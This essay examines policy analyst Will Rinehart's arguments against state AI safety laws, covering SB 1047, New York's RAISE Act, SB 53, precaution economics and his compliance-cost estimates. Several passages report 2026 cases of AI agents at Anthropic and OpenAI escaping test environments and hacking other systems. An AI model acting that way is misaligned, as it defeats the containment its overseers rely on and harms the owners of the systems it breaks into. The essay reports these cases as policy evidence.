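# Will Rinehart on AI regulation and state AI bills

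## Who is Will Rinehart, and why does he doubt AI policy built on risk?

Will Rinehart is an American policy analyst who writes about the law and economics of technology. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and often criticizes bills to regulate artificial intelligence, especially state bills. Some of these, such as California's SB 1047, aim to prevent a catastrophe by putting safety duties on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Others, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, cover software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Rinehart objects to both kinds on grounds of law and cost. His objections rest on the view that lawmakers are reacting to dangers that nobody has defined well and forgetting that delay also does harm.

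Rinehart grew up in Illinois and spent two years on a master's degree in new media and communication but left it unfinished to study economics, he recalls in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024). He worked on state budgets, energy and taxes at the Illinois Policy Institute in 2008 and was a summer fellow at the Progress & Freedom Foundation in 2009, according to Cato Unbound's *William Rinehart*. He then worked at the International Center for Law & Economics and TechFreedom, directed technology policy at the American Action Forum, and later took a senior research post at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *William Rinehart*.

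AEI was publishing his work by February 2024. That year he also wrote Techne, a newsletter at the online magazine The Dispatch. He has his own Substack newsletter, Exformation, with the tagline "Tech policy from an outsider, inside the beltway", according to Reletter's *Exformation*. In June 2026 he testified to the Senate Banking Committee as an AEI senior fellow, in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026). A month later he used the same job title in the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026).

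Rinehart focuses on the states because they are legislating on AI while Congress has struggled to pass a general AI law. This is partly because a Senate minority can block most bills, and the Institute for Law & AI counted seven Democratic senators whose votes Republicans would need. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, as the R Street Institute explains in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which favored the moratorium, interprets that margin as a deal to drop the issue and save the larger bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a national framework, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill to create one. In *Compromise Necessary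 but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) still expected that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would need a bipartisan bargain.

### The four fault lines

The August 2024 essay came out of about a dozen meetings over the previous year with people who wanted AI policy to take catastrophe seriously. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or to the overlapping rationalist community, and most were new to policy. Rinehart names none of them and gives only rough proportions such as "most" or "half", so the essay records his impressions of a small group. It is still the fullest statement of his disagreements with them.

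Rinehart begins by contrasting Washington, where people talk about regulatory scope and litigation, with San Francisco, where they talk about safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Only one person he met knew that AI regulation might conflict with the First Amendment, and that person had read Rinehart's own article on it. He searched two forums popular with the safety community for the relevant court cases and found nothing. He concluded that advocates were backing a bill, SB 1047, that courts would probably strike down. If he is right, the advocates had a bad legal strategy, but their ignorance of case law has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

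Almost everyone Rinehart met cited existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as their main motive. Most had a concrete date in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people in all areas. The forecasting site Metaculus then put it at May 24, 2033, and most of his contacts thought that was too early. They cared more about the next step, from AGI to a superintelligence far beyond any human mind. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to improve itself might make that jump very fast, a scenario he called "FOOM". Rinehart noticed a common assumption that a fast jump means a high chance of doom, which he does not accept.

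His reason is the third disagreement, over what existential risk means. He draws on the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism". Cowen argues that the future holds so many possibilities that every specific scenario is unlikely, and that AI catastrophe deserves no special alarm just for being one of them. Rinehart also repeats the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's complaint that people announce their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, without saying what would count as doom.

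Giansiracusa's complaint is fair. One person's 10 percent may refer to extinction this century and another's to a lasting dictatorship at any date, and Rinehart's own explanation of the term covers both outcomes. But the solution is to name an event and a date, and vague survey answers don't make the danger any larger or smaller.

Cowen's argument is weaker. A bridge may be unlikely to collapse in any particular way, yet likely enough to collapse in some way to justify closing the road. Extinction could likewise happen in many different ways. Agnosticism also applies to optimistic forecasts, since a future in which AI cures disease is a specific scenario too. One commenter on a reply to Cowen on the blog Astral Codex Ten called this style of argument "null hypothesis football," in which each side demands that the other carry the burden of proof.

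Events in 2026 gave the dispute a better-defined example. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems, and that the European Commission planned formal investigations. Stratechery's *The Implications of AI* lists an analysis headed "OpenAI Hacks Hugging Face", which refers to the company that hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software. Such an escape is well defined because an agent either leaves its test environment or does not. These cases don't establish a probability of extinction, but they show that one step in many loss-of-control scenarios has already happened at two leading developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole subject as a distant possibility.

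That autumn another AEI writer, Harper (2026), took the opposite line in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us*, arguing that an AI loosed on the world "would simply have no reason or impulse to do us any harm". But an agent can do harm without any such impulse, for example by breaking into someone else's server to finish a task. Rinehart's own recent position is closer than Harper's to that of the people he interviewed. In June 2026 he told senators that AI agents in finance "can fail in ways their designers did not foresee", that they can act faster than human overseers can follow, and that testing them before deployment is therefore harder. He asked Congress to plan for several plausible futures at once, which is a mild form of getting ahead of the problem.

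### The price of waiting

Rinehart calls the fourth fault line "We've got to get ahead of it." He heard Senator Amy Klobuchar use the phrase in a talk about deepfakes, and he sees the same instinct in the supporters of SB 1047. He identifies it with the precautionary principle, the view that possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. He answers with economics. He says Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized the case for precaution in 1974, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added the crucial caveat in 1994 that putting off a decision has drawbacks too.

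Arrow and Fisher were writing about land. Suppose a developer can build on a valley or leave it wild, building is irreversible, and people will later learn more about what the wild valley is worth. Even a risk-neutral planner, who looks only at average outcomes, should hold back more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest, because leaving the valley alone keeps both choices open. Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that makes an irreversible investment today gives up the option of waiting for more information, so the expected return has to exceed the cost by a margin. But waiting also means forgoing profits in the meantime.

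Suppose a new technology yields a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has a 90 percent chance of proving safe and yielding 50, and a 10 percent chance of proving harmful and causing a loss of 200. Launching now has an expected value of 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 35. A planner who waits gives up the 10, learns whether the technology is safe, and launches only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 = 45. Launching now is therefore the worse choice, even though its expected value is positive. Waiting is better whenever the expected loss it avoids (here 20) exceeds the gain it gives up (here 10). The table changes one assumption at a time.

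| Case | Launch now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 | 45 |
| First-period gain is 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Withdrawing the technology prevents the harm | 55 | 45 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 35 | 25 |
| A 1 percent chance of losing 20,000 | −140.5 | 49.5 |

If the first-period gain is 30, the planner should launch, which is Rinehart's point. He is right that some advocates of precaution ignore the gain lost by waiting. His example was Apple, which withheld its new AI features from Europe because of the rules there. But Dixit and Pindyck do not overturn Arrow and Fisher, since both works count what is lost by delay and both make waiting look better than a naive calculation would. It also doesn't help him to argue that the precautionary case rests on risk neutrality and that society should tolerate more risk. Arrow and Fisher assumed risk neutrality to show that precaution can make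 sense even for people who do not fear risk. Their result is stronger if people are risk-averse and weaker only if they prefer risk.

The bottom row applies to extinction. When the possible loss is vast and permanent, even a small chance of it outweighs a large gain from moving early. Rinehart's argument then holds only if people would learn nothing by waiting. This is its most promising version, because people may learn how to make AI safe mainly by building and using it. He nearly says this when he defends open-source models as "part of the project of searching for safe AI systems". The disagreement then depends on what people would learn during a year of delay, which his essay does not discuss.

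He goes further in one sentence, writing that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks". The claim matches a result in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model, people who are already comfortable gain little from extra consumption, so under common assumptions they accept only a small risk of extinction in return for growth. They accept far larger risks if AI also lengthens life, because they are then risking years of life to gain more of them.

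A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Someone with a 1 percent chance of dying each year can expect to live about 100 more years, and halving that chance doubles that to 200. If the change also carries a one-time risk of extinction, expected years still rise as long as that risk is below 50 percent. Discounting future years at 1 percent annually lowers the limit to 25 percent, which is still very high.

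The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that only people now alive count, and the limit falls steeply for anyone who gives weight to later generations. The second is that the choice is now or never. Suppose launching today carries a 10 percent extinction risk and so gives 180 expected years of life. Waiting a year means one more year at the old death rate and a 99 percent chance of living to see the launch. Waiting is better if it lowers the extinction risk below about 9.6 percent, a cut of less than half a percentage point. So the mortality argument is strong against never building advanced AI but weak against a delay that makes it even slightly safer. It is also hard to reconcile with agnosticism, since nobody can judge a large existential risk worth taking while holding that its probability means nothing.

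### Why he expects AI to spread slowly

Rinehart's second reason to resist urgency is that businesses can take decades to adopt a new technology. Automatic telephone switchboards had existed since the 1880s, but AT&T still employed some 180,000 operators at the peak in the 1930s and didn't begin the changeover in earnest until the 1960s and 1970s. The last hand-operated switchboard in the United States, in a California farming town, was automated in 1991. In *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, Rinehart (2024) cites the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who argue that nearly everything else AT&T did depended on how it switched calls, so the company had to adapt the rest of its business before it could benefit from automatic switchboards. Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity. They had been laid out around a central steam engine that drove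 the machinery through belts, and the large gains came after owners redesigned the floor.

The switchboard analogy is limited because, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) observes, much of what AI needs, such as data, computing power and cloud services, is already in place, and for many users AI is just another app. Installation should therefore go faster than it did for switchboards, even if reorganization does not. The 2026 figures seem to fit this pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent. The share of American businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 9.9 percent two years later, according to Census Bureau figures in Rinehart (2025),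 *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*.

Rinehart has changed what he emphasizes about AI and productivity. In 2024 he cited a survey from the freelancing company Upwork in which 77 percent of workers using AI said it had lowered their productivity or added to their workload. Such self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 trial he also cites, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had cut their task times by 20 percent, but it had increased them by 19 percent. By June 2026 Rinehart was telling senators that gains on individual tasks are large. Customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues an hour, and novices resolved 34 percent more. Law students were 50 to 130 percent more productive on five of six kinds of task.

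His remaining doubt concerns firms and whole economies. Danish surveys of 25,000 workers found average time savings of 2.8 percent and no measurable effect on pay or employment. Among more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, AI adoption raised labor productivity by 4 percent, with no significant effect at small firms. His AEI colleague Pethokoukis (2026) made the same point in November in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI*. But this evidence is dated, because the Danish surveys ended in 2024 and several of the trials used GPT-4, which is generations behind the agents firms can now buy.

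Rinehart wrote in a July op-ed that AI is in its "Wheat Belt stage", a reference to the region where tractors caught on some two decades before they reached the Corn Belt. He dismissed productivity growth of 10 percent a year as "utopian and unrealistic". His view is near that of the camp the Carnegie Endowment calls "the patient", who expect AI to need more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably. But in testimony a month earlier, he allowed that AI may also resemble the microscope, an invention that speeds up invention and can raise the long-run growth rate, which would make the tractor a doubtful guide to AI's pace.

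Rinehart's history of slow adoption is a good reply to forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, because a company has to reorganize before AI makes it much money. But even if he is right about the pace, his history is a poor reply to worries about loss of control, because a model can do damage without any reorganization. The agents that escaped in 2026, for example, were in their developers' own test environments.

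### Jobs and electricity bills

Rinehart has followed the evidence on unemployment longer than on any other AI risk. At the American Action Forum, he criticized forecasts of AI job losses in *Understanding AI’s Threat to the Labor Force* for lacking a baseline for comparison. He now accepts that young workers in exposed jobs such as programming and customer service are losing ground. His explanation is that chatbots let applicants apply to many jobs at once, and employers respond with more postings they may not mean to fill. Experienced people can still stand out through portfolios and referrals, which beginners lack.

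Some evidence fits the noisy-hiring explanation. After a large online labor platform introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters, the link between a well-matched letter and a callback weakened by 51 percent, and employers relied more on work histories. But noisy hiring and automation could both be reducing young workers' employment, and the trend is getting worse. Payroll data through June 2026 show employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, which is consistent with either explanation.

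He has also defended data centers against the charge that they drive up household electricity bills. Three senators had warned in December 2025 of increases of up to 25 percent by 2030 in places like Virginia. Rinehart (2026), in *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills*, traced the figure to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and set it beside a study that the consulting firm E3 had done for Virginia's legislature. E3 also got 25 percent, but only if data centers grew without constraint; with realistic limits the rise was 7 percent. He adds work from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on the years 2019 to 2024, which linked a 10 percent rise in a state's electricity demand to a price cut of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. (He also asked the chatbot Claude about the Carnegie Mellon assumptions and quoted its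 opinion that the study read like advocacy, which is no evidence at all.)

He concedes that these results describe the past, and later work has made that concession more important. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) finds that the Berkeley pattern does not hold in the territory of the grid operator PJM, which includes Virginia, his main example. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* finds that growing demand, including from data centers, is now adding to the older pressures on prices. His main conclusion holds up better than the historical numbers. He argues that whether households pay for the new power plants and lines depends on how regulators divide the cost, and that regulators could charge data centers for what they use.

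## Why did he oppose a pause on AI and California's SB 1047?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Exactly a year later, Rinehart (2024) objected in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* that almost nobody had asked what law would support a pause. The letter's only sentence on the point called for a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

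Rinehart saw a constitutional problem with a pause, because courts have treated software as speech, and a practical one, because the president has no clear power to order it. The letter's main request was for a voluntary pause, which would need no presidential order and raise no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains only governments.

### Is code speech?

Rinehart's constitutional argument relies on two court cases from the 1990s, when the US government required a license to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. He argued that the license rule was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In his case, the Sixth Circuit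 held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rinehart also cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a good but untested argument for a right to train a model on lawfully obtained data.

In March 2024 Rinehart wrote only that these precedents "might" limit a law. By May he was calling much of SB 1047 "probably illegal", though he cited the same two cases and the same remark by Villasenor. The industry group Chamber of Progress repeated the stronger claim in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* and cited two Supreme Court cases that protect online posts and video games. Neither case concerned what a program can do.

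Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, unlike Rinehart, wants to halt the race to superintelligence, supervised a legal study by Alex Mark. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute's page for the study, describes the analysis as a starting point. In the full paper, *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, since engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, because nobody uses weights to tell another person anything. Weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the Ninth Circuit did not extend its ruling.

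If that is right, a pause on large training runs would restrict only the running of a computation, and researchers could still publish their algorithms. Rinehart could instead argue that banning a model would burden its users' speech, because Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model.

The precedents he cites are also weaker than he suggests. *Bernstein* binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and the dispute ended without a new ruling. Rinehart leaves out a passage in *Junger* where the Sixth Circuit also said that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Courts have since upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection, exports of nuclear-reactor simulation software, and digital files for making untraceable guns. Mark and Scher report that the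 judges disagreed about whether software is speech but accepted the government's interest in regulating what it does.

If the First Amendment covers AI development, a pause is harder to defend than a safety test. An outright moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979, a district judge found that the government had met the standard and stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the case became moot after another newspaper printed similar material. Courts apply an easier test to a licensing system with clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal. The speech argument is therefore strongest against a moratorium and considerably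 weaker against SB 1047, which did not require a license.

### Who could order a pause?

Rinehart's argument about presidential power is stronger. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Rinehart found nothing in the act that would let a president stop a company from training a model in the United States. Mark and Scher agree, reading the act as a tool for securing supplies that might justify requiring reports on large training runs but not blocking a model's release.

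Rinehart argues that a president could not rely on emergency powers either, citing the Berman Amendments, which Congress passed to keep presidents from using sanctions powers against the flow of information. He concludes that Congress would probably have to write a new law. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion from the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The argument rules out a pause by executive order, but not one that Congress enacts.

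Rinehart had already criticized Biden's order in *Unpacking the Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued that most people were giving too little weight to its legal problems. He opened with a 1986 privacy law that requires police to get a warrant for stored email, but only for the first 180 days. Storage was expensive in 1986, and lawmakers did not expect people to keep messages for years. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A Closer Look at Federal Policy on AI*, his colleague at Utah State drew the lesson that definitions that suit today's technology can stay in law long after the technology has changed.

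The order's definition, which singled out models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, is a good test of that warning. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, and the total measures the scale of a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before anyone had challenged it in court, but by then California legislators had borrowed the threshold.

### SB 1047 as he read it

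State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, one of 31 AI bills before the California legislature in the spring of 2024, covered the next generation of frontier models. In *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), Rinehart put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the bill's threshold for coverage and Google's Gemini Ultra at half, and expected their successors to cross it. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer could not train or release the model if it still posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage.

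Fines would start at 10 percent of the cost of training and rise to 30 percent for later violations, and the attorney general could ask a judge to order a model deleted. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would set standards and collect fees. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify customers who might be training a covered model.

One of Rinehart's best objections was to a clause that also covered any model expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. He predicted a "cascading downward effect", and a simple calculation shows he was right to expect one. The performance standard was fixed at the level a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have reached in 2024. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance every year, a model trained in 2027 with an eighth as much computing would meet the same standard, and the law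 would cover companies far from the frontier.

Legislators removed that clause and required instead that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. They also removed a rule requiring sellers of computing power to publish uniform prices, which Rinehart saw as the kind of rate regulation telecom companies had fought over for decades.

In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024), written after the bill passed, Rinehart acknowledged the new cost test but said the core of the bill was the same. This understates the amendments. He does not mention that a nine-member board had replaced the Frontier Model Division. The board would set rules for audits, but developers could depart from its advice on preventing harm. Fines now required actual harm or an imminent threat. His complaint that the bill gave the state "a lot of power" to decide what is safe was therefore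 weaker in September than in May, though the courts and the attorney general would still make the final decisions.

His other legal objection, besides the one about speech, was fairly good but narrow. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston had argued that the customer checks violated the federal Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can tell the government about their customers without a subpoena or court order. But a court could have struck down the customer checks and kept the safety rules for developers in place.

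Rinehart also objected that the bill assumed advanced models would be dangerous, which experts dispute. The bill assumed less than that, because a developer whose tests found no serious danger could release the model. Legislators needed to believe only that some future model might be dangerous enough to justify testing. Rinehart quoted with approval the analyst Dean Ball, who said it was science fiction that models would commit crimes on their own or that weights would "escape" from data centers. After the hacking by escaped agents in 2026, calling the first of these science fiction looks dated.

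### How much care is "reasonable"?

The final bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. Rinehart considers such standards notoriously hard to define, and he illustrates the danger with a comment from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The commenter used a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of an accident P times the loss L:

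B < P × L

If AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the expected loss, P × L, is $10 trillion. The commenter concluded that the law would require any precaution costing up to that amount. Rinehart calls the result absurd and blames the attempt to write such ideas into law.

The mistake is in the formula's use. A precaution is worth only the risk it removes, so the right comparison is with the change in probability:

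B < (P before − P after) × L

A precaution justifies spending $10 trillion only if it cuts the risk from 10 percent to zero. One that cuts the risk to 9 percent justifies spending $1 trillion, and one that cuts it to 9.99 percent justifies $10 billion. A court also cannot require spending $10 trillion on each of several precautions, because together they cannot remove more than the original 10 percent.

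Ten billion dollars to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is far more than the $100 million that made a model subject to the bill, but the figure follows from the assumed 10 percent chance of ruin. If a product really carried such a risk, spending heavily to reduce it would be sensible, and anyone who finds the answer absurd probably doubts the 10 percent. The commenter also admitted that no court would hear the case, because nobody would be left to sue. The formula gives smaller figures for more ordinary dangers. If a cyberattack would cost $500 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening, a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $5 million.

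Defending the bill more generally, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that AI developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary accident law, a standard with centuries of precedent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, went through the final text clause by clause and asked what critics would prefer. The alternatives are to make developers liable for every harm, however careful they were, or to have officials dictate the tests, and a libertarian should like either even less than reasonable care. The bill also required courts to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its peers, which gives a company's lawyers a benchmark.

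These replies answer the charge that reasonable care means unlimited care. They are less useful to a developer who wants to know in advance which tests are enough, because centuries of precedent cover carts, barges and cars but not frontier models. The bill also went beyond existing law. Mowshowitz notes that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred, whereas accident suits normally begin after someone is hurt.

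SB 1047's defenders have the better case on the shutdown rule. Rinehart says that requiring a kill switch "inherently" raises a First Amendment issue, but shutting down a running program restricts what it does, and courts have usually let governments regulate that. Critics more often complained that the rule would end open release, because developers cannot shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. Brookings concedes that earlier wording was ambiguous, but the final text covered only copies the developer controlled.

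### The veto and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so no court tested Rinehart's prediction. Newsom's reasons differed from Rinehart's. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted with a rebuttal, Newsom questioned whether a law should single out models by cost and computing power instead of by the risks they pose. He then commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

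Meanwhile, New York was considering Assemblymember Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) called the bill's aim admirable but criticized its design. He mainly argued that safety depends on more than the model itself. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon still needs the ingredients, and AI companies increasingly rely on filters and live monitoring around a model to catch misuse. He cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can easily put even a "safe" model to malicious use. He also thought legislators were underestimating the hours of work compliance would take.

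All of that is true, but it is an odd reason to leave developers alone. The bill covered most of the companies that run the filters, and a safety protocol can include filters. When a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove the filters, which leaves the model's own behavior as the main safeguard. If safeguards are brittle, developers should test models assuming that somebody will break those safeguards, as Mowshowitz had argued about SB 1047.

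Rinehart also asked why a developer that passed an independent audit should still have to meet a separate test of reasonableness. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its safety plan, but the plan itself could be bad. He could fairly have asked that courts count an audit in the developer's favor. He questioned why developers must keep records for five years, but investigators need those records after something goes wrong.

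### What the later laws changed

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to the privacy association IAPP. Both states had moved from regulating how developers build models to requiring them to disclose their safety practices.

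| | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | 10^26 FLOP; the most duties for firms with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | No training or release with unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
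| Shutdown | Required | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Customer checks | Required | Required | Not required |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board with advisory guidance | Existing emergency services office |
| Largest fine | 30 percent of training cost | The same, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million |

SB 53 met most of Rinehart's practical objections. Another critic of SB 1047 wrote in *More on SB 53* that the new bill dropped its predecessor's "vague and impossible to comply with" rules on how companies develop models. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments cut the fine from $10 million. The analysis also lists the developer Anthropic among the bill's supporters. New York's final law likewise relies on disclosure, so a developer no longer faces the combination of audit and reasonableness test that Rinehart criticized.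 But New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which revives part of the Frontier Model Division. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences between the states minor but meaningful.

The speech objection is now different because a disclosure law doesn't restrict code but makes companies speak. The First Amendment also limits compelled speech. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 has a better chance in court because a report on safety tests is more factual and less political. Even so, compelled speech is now a more promising ground for a challenge than *Bernstein*.

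Neither state accepted his view that catastrophic risk is too contested a basis for a law. SB 53 concerns incidents that could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, as MultiState (2025) summarizes it. The computing threshold from Biden's revoked order also remains in use. A draft federal bill in June 2026 again defined frontier models by 10^26 FLOP, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross that threshold, and it will become outdated in the way Rinehart warned about in 2023. The revenue test reduces this problem by keeping the most demanding duties away from small firms. But it doesn't address small, efficiently trained models that could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold, a problem critics had already raised with SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

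## How does he estimate what AI laws cost, and do the numbers hold?

In 2025 Rinehart made his own estimates of what complying with AI laws would cost. He began with two California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, then covered New York's RAISE Act and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The hours he starts from are debatable, but a bigger problem is that his dollar totals for the California rules are about ten times what his own inputs yield.

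### From hours to billions

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, started from official figures. The California Privacy Protection Agency had drafted rules under a law that voters approved in 2020. One rule would require businesses to write a risk assessment when their use of personal information posed a significant risk to privacy. Another would require businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, to tell those people about the software and let them opt out.

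In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated firms' costs for the agency. They multiplied the hours each firm would need by an hourly wage and by the number of firms. For risk assessments, they allowed 120 hours at $56.40, an average of clerical, compliance and legal wages, which comes to $6,768 per firm. For automated decisions, they allowed 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time at $91.14, or $21,874 to $32,810 per firm.

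The privacy law covered 52,326 firms, but nobody knew how many of them the two rules would affect. Behnke and colleagues averaged three guesses (25, 50 and 100 percent) and got first-year costs of $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. They assumed each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first.

Rinehart then added up ten years of costs as a present value, which expresses future costs as one sum today and counts later years for less. He used a discount rate of 2 percent, so $100 due in a year counts as about $98 now. If F is the first-year cost and A is the cost of each of the nine later years, the sum is:

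Present value = F + A/1.02 + A/1.02² + … + A/1.02⁹ = F + 8.16 × A

He also disliked the averaging and preferred to assume that all 52,326 firms would have to comply. That assumption gives an upper limit but a poor best guess, because a firm that never uses software for important decisions has little to do under the second rule. In his most extreme version, he replaced official wages with market rates, reasonably assuming that small firms would hire outsiders. But his rate for programmers, $395 an hour from a site that crowdsources contract data, comes to $790,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

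### The tenfold gap

Rinehart reports a ten-year cost of $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments using the official figures, but those inputs cannot produce a total that high. The first year costs $207 million and each later year costs at most $62 million, so ten years cost at most 207 + 9 × 62 = $765 million. Discounting lowers that maximum to 207 + 8.16 × 62 = $713 million.

For automated decisions, the first year costs $835 million and each later year at most $250 million. Ten years therefore cost at most $3.1 billion, or $2.9 billion discounted, but he reports $18 billion to $28 billion. His other totals have a similar discrepancy.

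| Ten-year cost, in billions of dollars | From his inputs | As published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official estimate | 0.46–0.71 | 4.4–7 |
| Automated decisions, official estimate | 1.9–2.9 | 18–28.3 |
| Risk assessments, all firms | 0.8–1.2 | 7.6–12 |
| Automated decisions, all firms | 3.2–4.9 | 31–49 |
| Risk assessments, all firms at market wages (upper figure) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Risk assessments, all firms, hours from Claude and Grok | 4.8–7.5 | 47.3–74.1 |

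The fourth row uses 300 hours per firm, the midpoint of the official range. Rinehart says he would rather use 360 hours, which would raise the upper figure to $5.9 billion, still about an eighth of the figure he published.

In the official assessment, Behnke and colleagues estimated that the whole package of rules would cost an average of $1 billion a year, or about $10 billion over the decade, with cybersecurity audits accounting for more than half of the first-year cost. Rinehart's totals for the two smaller parts alone add up to between $22 billion and $35 billion.

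The factor stays so close to ten that it suggests a single slip in the calculation, but the article does not show the formula, and AEI's page has no correction. Rinehart's preferred estimate for the two rules together, which assumes that all firms comply and uses official wages, was $39 billion to $61 billion. The corrected figure is about $4 billion to $6 billion. That is still a substantial cost, and legislators in other states with similar bills had good reason to want to know it.

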